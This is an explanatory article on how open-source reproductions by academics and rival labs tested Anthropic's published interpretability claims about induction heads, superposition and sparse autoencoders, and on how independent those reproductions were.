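# How open-source reproductions tested AI labs' interpretability claims and opened them to academic research

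## What labs published on the web and what outsiders could check

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. Most of the work now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. Training adjusts a model's millions or billions of numerical parameters until its predictions improve. Because nobody writes the model's rules by hand, its developers end up with a working system but no account of how it works.

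Much of the best-known interpretability research comes from the companies that build AI models, above all Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Since 2021 Anthropic has published its interpretability findings mainly on its own website, without a journal's peer review, and often about models whose internals only its staff can examine. A *lab claim* is a finding that an AI company publishes itself, usually without peer review. Academics, students and rival companies have since tried to test such claims, mostly on *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download. Having the parameters lets them read and change what happens inside the model.

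### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* website dates from December 2021. A transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models, and a circuit is a group of its parts that together do some identifiable job. The name also refers to an earlier series called "Circuits" in Distill, an online journal known for interactive diagrams. Distill had gone on hiatus by then, so, according to the site, the team followed another researcher's habit of building a website for each project.

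The articles are very long, and many include interfaces where readers can click through thousands of components and see the text that activates each one. Informal notes, exercises and short updates appear alongside the full papers. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's team asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Outsiders saw some of this work before it was published. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) thanked fifteen people besides their own colleagues for detailed comments, and included a section of "Comments & Replications" by researchers they had invited. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had done the same in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. But the process had no editor who could demand another experiment or reject the article.

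### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. These numbers, called *activations*, change with every input, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. In a typical transformer layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. A *neuron* is one unit of the MLP, and its activation is a single number.

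Trying to understand a language model by finding out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks that had to compress a list of made-up properties into fewer numbers and then recover the list. With five properties and two numbers, the network kept only the two most important properties when all five were often active, but stored more than two when they were rarely active.

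A simpler case shows why rarity matters. The joint activation of two neurons can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, with three arrows of length 1 from the centre, 120 degrees apart, each representing one property. If only the first property is present, with strength 1, the activation lies at the tip of the first arrow. Measuring that point along each arrow gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a standard component that sets negative numbers to zero, turns this into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two properties appear together, each with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each property present reads at half its true strength. The more often properties appear together, the more errors the scheme makes. If the first arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activation changes whichever property is present, so it would look polysemantic to anyone who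 examined it alone.

Elhage and colleagues had built their own data, so they knew the right answer, but they wrote that it was very unclear how much of their results would carry over to real networks. They offered three possible definitions of "feature", their word for the properties, without settling on one. Later research mostly uses *feature* for something one can download and inspect, namely one direction that a separate program has learned from a model's activations, together with how strongly that direction is active on a given input.

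### Induction heads

The Thread's first widely known finding was the *induction head*, a type of attention head. Suppose a text mentions "Zelda Quimby" and, a page later, "Zelda" again. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Zelda" and raises the probability of "Quimby". It can find that token because a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer copies into each token some information about the one before it. A model with one layer can't have induction heads, because the two steps must happen in sequence.

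Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. When a random sequence of tokens repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. Using random tokens rules out the possibility that the head has merely learned which words tend to go together. They hypothesised more broadly that these heads produce most of *in-context learning*, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to work from.

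### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie in superposition, someone has to find the directions, and the tool for that became the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. The full set that one autoencoder has learned is its *dictionary*. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activations at one token, a list of $n$ numbers. The encoder turns them into $m$ feature strengths, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$:

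$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

$W_e$ and $W_d$ are tables of learned weights, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Bricken and colleagues fixed every column at length 1; otherwise training could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to match, and so dodge the penalty in the last formula. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over all the activation samples:

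$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

The three arrows show what the penalty is for. Suppose they make up the dictionary, the offsets are zero, and the activation lies along the first arrow at distance 2. Strengths of 2, 0 and 0 rebuild it perfectly. So do strengths of 3, 1 and 1, because the three arrows cancel when added in equal amounts. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty separates them. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

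Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the MLP of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation samples. Their dictionaries held from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied the one with 4,096 features most closely. One of its features is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron is this specific to Arabic. The neuron that tracks the feature best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well. Pinning features at high values changed the generated text to match. Changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations in this way is called *steering*.

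Some features in the dictionary are *dead*, meaning they never or almost never become active, so they take up space and describe nothing.

A *transcoder* is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input rather than to reconstruct existing activations. Its training loss has the same form, with the MLP's true output in place of $\mathbf{x}$ in the error term. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers replaced a model's MLPs with a version that spans several layers. They then drew *attribution graphs*, which show how features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

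### L0 and loss recovered

Two figures appear in nearly every paper on sparse autoencoders. One is *L0*, the average number of features active on one token. If four tokens have 12, 20, 9 and 15 active features, L0 is 14. Lower values make the description easier to read. L0 has no slope for training to follow, so the loss penalises the features' total strength instead of their number.

*Loss recovered* measures how much of the model's predictive performance survives when the autoencoder's version replaces the real activations. A language model's loss is a score for its next-token predictions, and lower is better. Say the loss is 3.0 with the model intact, 5.0 with the layer removed, and 3.2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place. Then

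$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{5.0-3.2}{5.0-3.0} = \frac{1.8}{2.0} = 90\%$$

Bricken and colleagues reported that their dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss difference caused by deleting the layer, and that one of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They warned that this measure makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because a model with a whole layer deleted is an especially bad baseline. Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0 and the model with the autoencoder has a loss of 3.2. If filling the layer with its average activation gives a loss of 3.5, the autoencoder recovers 0.3 of the 0.5 difference, or 60%. Deleting the layer would give a higher loss, and so a higher percentage for the same autoencoder. They added that training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP reaches similarly high percentages, but marked that experiment "data not shown", so readers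 could not check the result from the paper.

### What a stranger could test

Readers can check some of the Thread's arguments by hand. Bricken and colleagues argued that removing superposition wouldn't by itself make each neuron respond to a single feature. They supported this with a model that has one on-or-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for the first input, the model predicts that token correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two of the inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Readers can still dispute how much this example shows about real models.

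Checking other parts requires running code. Elhage and colleagues released a notebook that regenerates several of their figures, which is easy because the model is tiny and the data synthetic. Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on the Pile, a public text collection, instead of Anthropic's internal data, "to make our experiments more reproducible", and added an appendix of advice on training sparse autoencoders. A note there explains that the error term is an average over the elements of the activation vector, while the sparsity penalty is a sum. Someone who coded the formula as printed would make the error term 512 times larger for a 512-neuron layer, so the published value of $\lambda$ would no longer give the same balance between the two terms.

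Outsiders usually had no access to the model itself. They could browse the features that Anthropic displayed, but they couldn't run new text through the network or alter it. This was most limiting where the evidence was weakest. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and switched off attention heads one at a time to see what each contributed, but only in the small models, because the procedure took so much computation. For the large models, they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning "Medium, Correlational". A sceptic would naturally want to run the missing experiment, but outsiders didn't have the large models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) was even harder for outsiders to check, because it studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial product whose customers see only its output.

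Anthropic has since made the methods easier to try. Alongside *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), which reports findings about Claude, it published code for the core methods, a demonstration on open-weight models through the site Neuronpedia, and commentary by invited experts. Outsiders can now check within days whether the technique gives similar results on another model, but only Anthropic can directly test whether the findings hold for Claude.

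### Rerunning, rebuilding and extending

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines *reproducibility* as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines *replicability* as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data, and *generalizability* as the extent to which a result applies in other contexts or populations.

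The committee admitted that whole fields use "reproduced" and "replicated" in opposite senses. In computing, for example, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, had them the other way round until its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them. Since then, ACM has counted a result as "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original authors' materials, and as "replicated" when the team develops its own materials completely independently.

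A looser term is more practical for lab claims about neural networks, because outsiders often have the method but not the model. A *reproduction* is any new test of a lab's claim by people other than its authors, on the same model or another. It is a *re-implementation* if they rebuild the method from its written description, without the authors' code. Most reproductions of Anthropic's work use a different model from the original, so in the committee's terms they test generalizability at least as much as replicability.

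An *open release* is the publication of code, model weights or trained components for anyone to use. It makes claims easier to test but does not test them. An *extension* applies a method in a setting the original work did not cover, and may succeed or fail without settling the original claim.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, combined reproduction, open release and extension in his work on the 2023 article. Before commenting on the article, he trained a sparse autoencoder on an open-source one-layer model to test the claim that the features these autoencoders find make sense to people. He published his training code and two trained autoencoders. He also pursued a question of his own by measuring how many neurons each feature's direction draws on.

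### Verdicts and independence

The National Academies committee wrote that the success of a replication may be a matter of degree rather than a pass or a fail. Three verdicts are enough for lab claims. A claim is *confirmed* if it held as stated, *qualified* if it held only in part or under certain conditions, and *not supported* if the test produced no evidence for it or produced evidence against it.

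One article may make several claims that need separate tests. For example, testing whether induction heads exist in small models does not show whether they account for most in-context learning in large ones.

A claim labeled "not supported" may still be true. The National Academies committee stressed that studies involve many small choices, and that even a careful, honestly reported study may fail to replicate. In interpretability, common explanations for a failure are too little training data, a badly chosen $\lambda$, or a smaller model that never learned the thing in question. When a re-implementation on a different model fails, the problem could lie in the claim, the re-implementation, or the change of model. A success is easier to interpret because the finding held despite these changes.

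A replication need not be independent under the committee's definition, which allows the original investigators to replicate a study in their own lab. Bricken and colleagues did something close to that. They trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and found a matching Arabic feature, whose activity correlated with that of the first at 0.91. This is good evidence that the feature was not a fluke of one training run, but it does not protect against a mistake in the team's shared code or a blind spot in how its members judge features.

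A reproduction is independent to the extent that its authors had no part in the original, work for someone else, wrote their own code, and chose for themselves what to test and whether to publish. Few reproductions meet all these conditions. Nanda co-authored the 2022 article on induction heads before he replicated work as an outsider in 2023. Bricken and colleagues had discussed their preliminary results with the people they invited to comment, and invited comments appear beneath the article they discuss, hosted by its authors. By 2026 Nanda was leading the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic. He tested some of the July findings on an open-weight model, again at Anthropic's invitation, for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

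This doesn't make the experiments bad, but the people whose claim was being tested decided whether to invite a test and whether to publish it. An uninvited researcher with a discouraging result would have had to publish it independently. The best remedy is for replicators to publish their materials too, as Nanda did in 2023, so that readers who distrust an invited replication can still check the work.

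## Testing induction heads and superposition claim by claim

Reproducing a long article starts with splitting it into claims that could fail separately. The replicator then chooses an open model for each claim and writes down, before running anything, which results would confirm it, qualify it or give it no support. A replicator who skips this can usually find a measure or model afterwards that supports the verdict they hoped for.

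The 2022 article on induction heads is a good one to practise on, because Olsson and colleagues had already graded their own evidence. They separated the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning from the claim that they contribute most of it, and rated each for small and large models. With hindsight, a plan for testing the article could look like this:

| Claim | Test on open models | Confirmed | Qualified | Not supported |
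|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form in models with two or more layers | Score every attention head on repeated random tokens | Some heads score far above chance in every model | They do so in some models only | No head does |
| They contribute to in-context learning | Remove them, then remove as many random heads from the same layers | Removing them does more damage in every model | It does more damage in some models only | It does no more damage in any model |
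| They account for most in-context learning in large models | The same removal, in the largest models available | More than half of in-context learning disappears | More than half disappears, but only in some models or on one measure | Less than half disappears |

The last two rows depend on a measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues subtracted a model's loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. Early in training this gap was below 0.15, and it jumped to about 0.4 in the same short period when induction heads formed. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. They noted that many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean *few-shot learning*, where a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. They preferred the loss gap because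 it didn't depend on a choice of tasks.

### Finding the heads in other models

Two replications appeared beneath the article. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, reported on two-layer transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. His team found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, as Anthropic had described. They then tested that description by replacing a head's attention pattern with a simple hand-written rule and comparing the increase in loss with the increase from deleting the head. For example, if the model's loss is 3.00 intact, 3.40 with an induction head deleted and 3.14 with the rule in place, the rule recovers 0.26 of the 0.40 difference, or 65%.

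The rule "always attend to the token before" recovered 99% of what the previous-token head's attention pattern contributes to the model's predictions. For the induction head, Redwood's rule attended to the first token of the text and to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and recovered about 65%. Letting the rule also use matches two tokens long recovered a further 10%. Anthropic's account of the previous-token head was therefore nearly complete, while the simplest account of the induction head left out about a third of what the attention pattern contributes.

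Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, tested whether induction heads exist in models that Anthropic had no part in training. With computing time from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, he applied the article's behavioural definition to two public model families, OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. He found what he called potential induction heads in both, mostly from the middle layers onwards. The qualifier was appropriate because his test records only where a head attends and which token it makes more likely, so it can't distinguish between two possible mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues had seen signs that some of these heads in GPT-2 work differently: an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

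Later work has confirmed the behaviour in the first row of the table. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight of the small open models it covers. Their scores range from 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. A score of 1 means that a head puts all its attention on the right earlier token.

### Taking the heads out

Anthropic's researchers had removed attention heads only from models of up to six layers, although the largest model in their article had 13 billion parameters. By 2024 anyone could download a larger one. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Meta's Llama-3-8B and the Chinese model InternLM2-20B. They took the 1% or 3% of heads that scored highest on repeated random tokens and replaced each head's output with its average over unrelated text,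 so that it no longer carried information about the prompt. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

In one task, the prompt contained ten short letter sequences, labelled "Foo" if they alternated, like X H X H, and "Bar" if they did not, and the model had to label another. Guessing gives 50%. Llama scored 91.3% intact, 85.9% without a random 1% of its heads and 59.7% without the top 1% of its induction heads (about ten heads out of 1,024). InternLM2 scored 88.1% intact, 86.9% after the random removal and 73.4% after the induction heads were removed.

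Results varied more on ordinary language tasks. When Llama classified whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads took away 63.8% of the benefit of ten examples over none, while removing random heads took away 11.8%. For detecting hate speech, removing induction heads had about the same effect as removing random ones. Crosbie and Shutova also pointed out that such experiments can show that a component matters, but not that it is the only one that does.

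In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a made-up task. Each sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters with randomly assigned labels, followed by another picture of one of those characters, which the model had to label. For a while the model guessed between the two labels. Then its accuracy rose to nearly 100% as induction heads formed, much like the jump Anthropic had described.

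Singh and colleagues removed the second layer's eight heads one at a time. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other changed it almost not at all. But when they left the strongest head on and switched off the other seven, the model still got about 98% right. Because the heads could substitute for one another, removing a single head revealed very little about its importance. A test that counted a claim as "not supported if removing a head makes no difference" would have wrongly found these heads unimportant.

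The same problem affects a later test in *Reading Without a Reader*, which removed only the top induction head from each small model and measured how well the model still copied repeated text. The effect was clear in three models outside the GPT-2 family, but weak or statistically insignificant in GPT-2 models. GPT-2 may have spare heads that can do the same job. In the same experiments, removing the MLP from the head's layer did as much damage as removing the head, or more. The claim in the second row of the table holds for many models, with some doubt about GPT-2, but copying is about the easiest test of an induction head.

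### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which other researchers had described shortly before. A function-vector head carries a compact summary of the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model prompts with ten examples of one task, such as words paired with their opposites, and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. A head scores highly if this makes the model more likely to give the right answer.

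"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" scored attention heads as induction heads and as function-vector heads in 12 open models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score were mostly different, with no overlap in seven of the models. The scores were still related: function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse was also true. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that do part of the work of function-vector heads.

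Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced it severely, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

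This would explain Crosbie and Shutova's result if some of their top induction heads also carried function vectors, but it may not be the whole explanation. In another experiment, they left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to the tokens that an induction head would look at, such as the labels that had followed earlier examples. Performance on the letter and word patterns again fell a long way. Their tasks also suited copying, because the right answer was always a label, such as "Foo", that the prompt already contained.

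Yin and Steinhardt got a different result when they switched to Anthropic's measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads now mattered more than function-vector heads, though by a smaller margin as the models grew. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered more than random heads. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's strong results in small models, but the two groups chose and removed heads differently.

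The evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models depends on how in-context learning is defined. Yin and Steinhardt call few-shot learning the most standard definition, and under it the claim is not supported. Under Anthropic's own definition, the claim is partly supported at best. Induction heads matter more than the main alternative, but that doesn't show they account for more than half of in-context learning. A replicator who had not specified the measure in advance could have published either conclusion from the same 12 models.

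### Pythia and the course of training

Anthropic's argument relied heavily on timing, since induction heads and in-context learning appeared together during training. Testing this requires *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at many points in its training, but companies usually release only the finished model. EleutherAI built the Pythia models to fill this gap. *Pythia* (2023) reports finding no existing suite that provided checkpoints for models trained on the same data in the same order, with consistent designs across sizes. EleutherAI put this consistency ahead of getting the best performance out of each model.

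Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They cover the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Anthropic had saved 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, and acknowledged that this made the large models' curves harder to judge.

Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads through eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, which is roughly 2 billion tokens into training at about 2.1 million tokens per step. That is close to the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens at which Anthropic had seen its jump, though the agreement is rough because Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. Function-vector heads appeared much later, at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens. Few-shot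 accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising through the rest of training.

Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed from function-vector heads into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that a model learns early and later replaces with a better one. They concede that this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads. The idea would fit the 2022 article, where Olsson and colleagues called their case stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training.

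Watching checkpoints can't show that the later heads needed the earlier ones, so testing this requires changing the training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using Pythia's published configuration to train two models of a billion parameters each. They trained one normally and excluded from the other's loss any token that it could have predicted by copying. If a text mentions "Zelda Quimby" twice, for example, the second "Quimby" doesn't count, because the pair has occurred before. This rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

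The altered model developed fewer and weaker induction heads and never went through the sudden jump. It was 66% less accurate than the normal model at continuing repeated random sequences. Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying one, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The normal model averaged 20.6% accuracy and the altered one 19.5%. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers chose examples that excluded it, the normal model fell to 15.1% and the altered one reached 22.1%.

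This counts against the idea that a model must go through the induction jump before it can learn other kinds of in-context learning. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for induction heads, because the altered model still had some, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind. With scores around 20%, it is also unclear how far the result applies to much more capable models.

Şahin and colleagues also tracked Anthropic's loss gap during training. It rose suddenly in the normal model and seemed to get worse in the altered one, although the two models did about equally well on the 34 tasks. When the researchers counted only tokens that copying couldn't supply, the normal model's sudden rise disappeared. The original metric mostly measured how well a model copies repeated text, so it is less surprising that the heads that copy such text did so well on it.

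### Rebuilding the toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's other 2022 article, was much easier to rebuild. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of property strengths and $W$ a table of learned weights, then $W\mathbf{x}$ is the compressed version, and the whole network fits on one line:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$$

The researcher decides how often each property occurs and how heavily errors on it count. Anyone with a laptop can train such a network, and several people did before the article came out. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reported reproducing its basic results. According to a note by Elhage and colleagues, they all wrote their own implementations from an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code is very unlikely to have produced those results.

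Two of the replicators also qualified the article's findings. The article contains *phase diagrams*, which map whether a network leaves out a property, gives it a direction of its own or stores it in superposition, depending on how rare and how important the property is. Sachan found that these diagrams look quite different when another activation function replaces the ReLU. The replications confirm that superposition occurs in such networks, but where it begins depends on the activation function, so the boundaries may not carry over to a language model that uses a different one.

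McGrath worked out the exact average loss for the smallest case, with two properties, one number to store them in and no offset $\mathbf{b}$. Anthropic had found that the network could store the properties as opposites, with weights of 1 and −1. McGrath found another solution, which he called the "confused feature" regime, where both weights are about 0.71 and the network can't distinguish the properties.

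A little arithmetic shows why that can be the better choice. Suppose the properties have strengths 0.8 and 0.6. With opposite weights the network returns 0.2 and 0, and the squared errors add up to 0.72. With equal weights it returns 0.7 for both, and the errors add up to only 0.02. But if the first property appears alone at 0.8, opposite weights recover it perfectly, while equal weights return 0.4 and 0.4, for an error of 0.32. Say each property is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and its strength is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For these exact weights, the average errors are

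$$\text{opposite: } \frac{p^2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{equal: } \frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}$$

and the two are the same at $p = 4/7$. Above that, when both properties matter equally and are present most of the time, blurring them together gives the lower error. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could be a solution unless the properties tended to occur together.

Even many successful replications of a toy model provide little evidence about language models. The network is so simple, and its data so fully specified, that anyone competent who follows the recipe should get the same result. It is still uncertain whether language models resemble the toy model by storing a definite list of properties, each absent from most inputs, as directions. Testing this requires a network whose designers did not choose how it would store information.

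### The Othello prediction

One such test involved a transformer trained to predict the next move in games of Othello, with every move picked at random from the legal ones. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the toy-model article, had worked on it with other colleagues. To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they trained *probes*, small separate models that predict a fact from a network's activations. A probe with a hidden layer could tell whether a square was empty, black or white, but a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, could not. When the researchers edited the activations until the first probe indicated a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board, so it was evidently using the information.

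This seemed to contradict the framework of Elhage and colleagues, which assumes that networks represent features as directions, so a linear probe should be able to read them. Chris Olah, the article's senior researcher, argued that the network might still be using directions, but for a different set of features. Neel Nanda independently had the same idea and tested it.

Nanda found that the network represents each square as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white, which makes sense for a network that plays both sides in turn. This explains why linear probes had failed to detect black and white. If the player to move is coded as +1 for Black and −1 for White, and each piece as +1 if it belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, then a piece is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't produce this product,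 but a probe with a hidden layer can. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "my opponent's" worked. Nanda could also edit the network's representation of the board along the probes' directions, and the network then made moves that were legal on the edited board.

Most evidence in this field comes from looking for a pattern and finding it. Here the available evidence pointed against the hypothesis, but its defenders committed to a way it could still be right, and the experiment could have proved them wrong. Nanda called this an informal pre-registered prediction, and it is the closest either case comes to a test with criteria set in advance.

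Nanda's Othello result still has limits. A defender of linear features can answer any failed probe by saying that the researchers looked for the wrong features, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. That reply is only convincing when somebody names the right features and finds them, as Nanda did. The result also does not test superposition, since a network can represent features as directions without representing more features than it has dimensions. Nanda listed superposed neurons in the Othello network as something still to look for.

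### Comments by invitation

Anthropic followed the journal Distill in printing invited replications, and in the toy-model article the authors also replied to several of the comments. This gave replicators a chance to find bugs before publication, and it put a master's student's work on the same page as the claim it tested. Not all the comments were favorable, as McGrath's correction shows.

The weakness lies more in what the guests chose to test. Scherlis and Lieberum both checked that induction heads exist and behave as described, which was already the best-supported part of the article. Neither tested whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, and academics didn't publish tests of that claim until 2024 and 2025. Similarly, several people in the toy-model comments reran the basic results, but none mentions rerunning the experiments that link superposition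 to *adversarial examples*, inputs with small alterations that fool a network.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture built artificial data from a known set of features and found that a sparse autoencoder recovered those features almost exactly. When they tried the same method on the activations of a small language model, the results were inconclusive. They suspected that their autoencoders were too small or hadn't been trained for long enough.

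## Rebuilding sparse autoencoders from the published description

Anthropic's October 2023 article made sparse autoencoders famous, ten months after Conjecture published an inconclusive report on essentially the same method. Outsiders were already rebuilding sparse autoencoders before Anthropic's article appeared, and Conjecture had made some of the same mistakes that replicators later made.

### From Conjecture's report to Anthropic's article

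The AI company Conjecture posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report, on a forum in December 2022, so this was a lab claim too. The team made artificial data by mixing a few directions at a time from a set with twice as many directions as dimensions. After training sparse autoencoders on this data, they matched each true direction with the closest one in the dictionary and measured the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles. The match was good across an almost tenfold range of sparsity penalties and for dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features.

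A real model has no known true directions to compare with, so the team looked for indirect signs of a good setting, such as the point where dead features begin to appear. On a six-layer language model, these signs looked quite different from those in the artificial case, and even the largest dictionaries had no dead features.

Lee Sharkey, who led the write-up, later attributed part of the trouble to dividing the penalty by the number of features in the dictionary. The penalty therefore weakened as the dictionary grew, which made good settings harder to find. He also regretted publishing a figure of over 100,000 features for a model with 256 dimensions, because many readers took it more seriously than the team's caveats warranted. In April 2023, the team suggested in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* that their first autoencoders had been severely undertrained.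 On a far smaller model, the plots looked much more like those from artificial data. The team estimated that a layer with 64 neurons held about 600 features that a person could easily label, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

Conjecture kept its code private. In June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith rebuilt the artificial-data experiment and put their own code on GitHub, where others could extend it. That September their work grew into a paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, for which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders mainly on the *residual stream* of two Pythia models. The residual stream is the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to.

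To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from text on which it was active, then use the description to predict its activity on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of about 0.3, so many descriptions were rough at best. Across 150 features per method, the autoencoder's features still scored far higher in the early layers than the model's raw dimensions, random directions or two standard statistical decompositions. This advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, independent component analysis, one of the statistical methods, did about as well, and in the last layer the autoencoder was barely ahead.

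Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's predictions. A model that reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" should continue with "Bob". They ran a second version with Bob replaced by Vanessa, copied feature strengths from the second run into the first, and counted how many features they had to change before the predictions matched. The autoencoder needed fewer changes than principal component analysis, another statistical method. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lost this advantage, which suggests that sparsity produced it. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a peer-reviewed venue, published the paper under the same title, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

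Anthropic's article followed on 4 October 2023. A member of Cunningham's team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that the parallel work served "as a form of replication". That is fair, although both groups built on Conjecture's 2022 report and knew each other's work. Conjecture had thanked Trenton Bricken, the Anthropic article's first author, for comments on the report, and Anthropic thanked four of the Cunningham paper's five authors for feedback on its article. Sharkey, who supervised Cunningham's project, rejected the idea that the project reproduced Anthropic's results, since it came out first.

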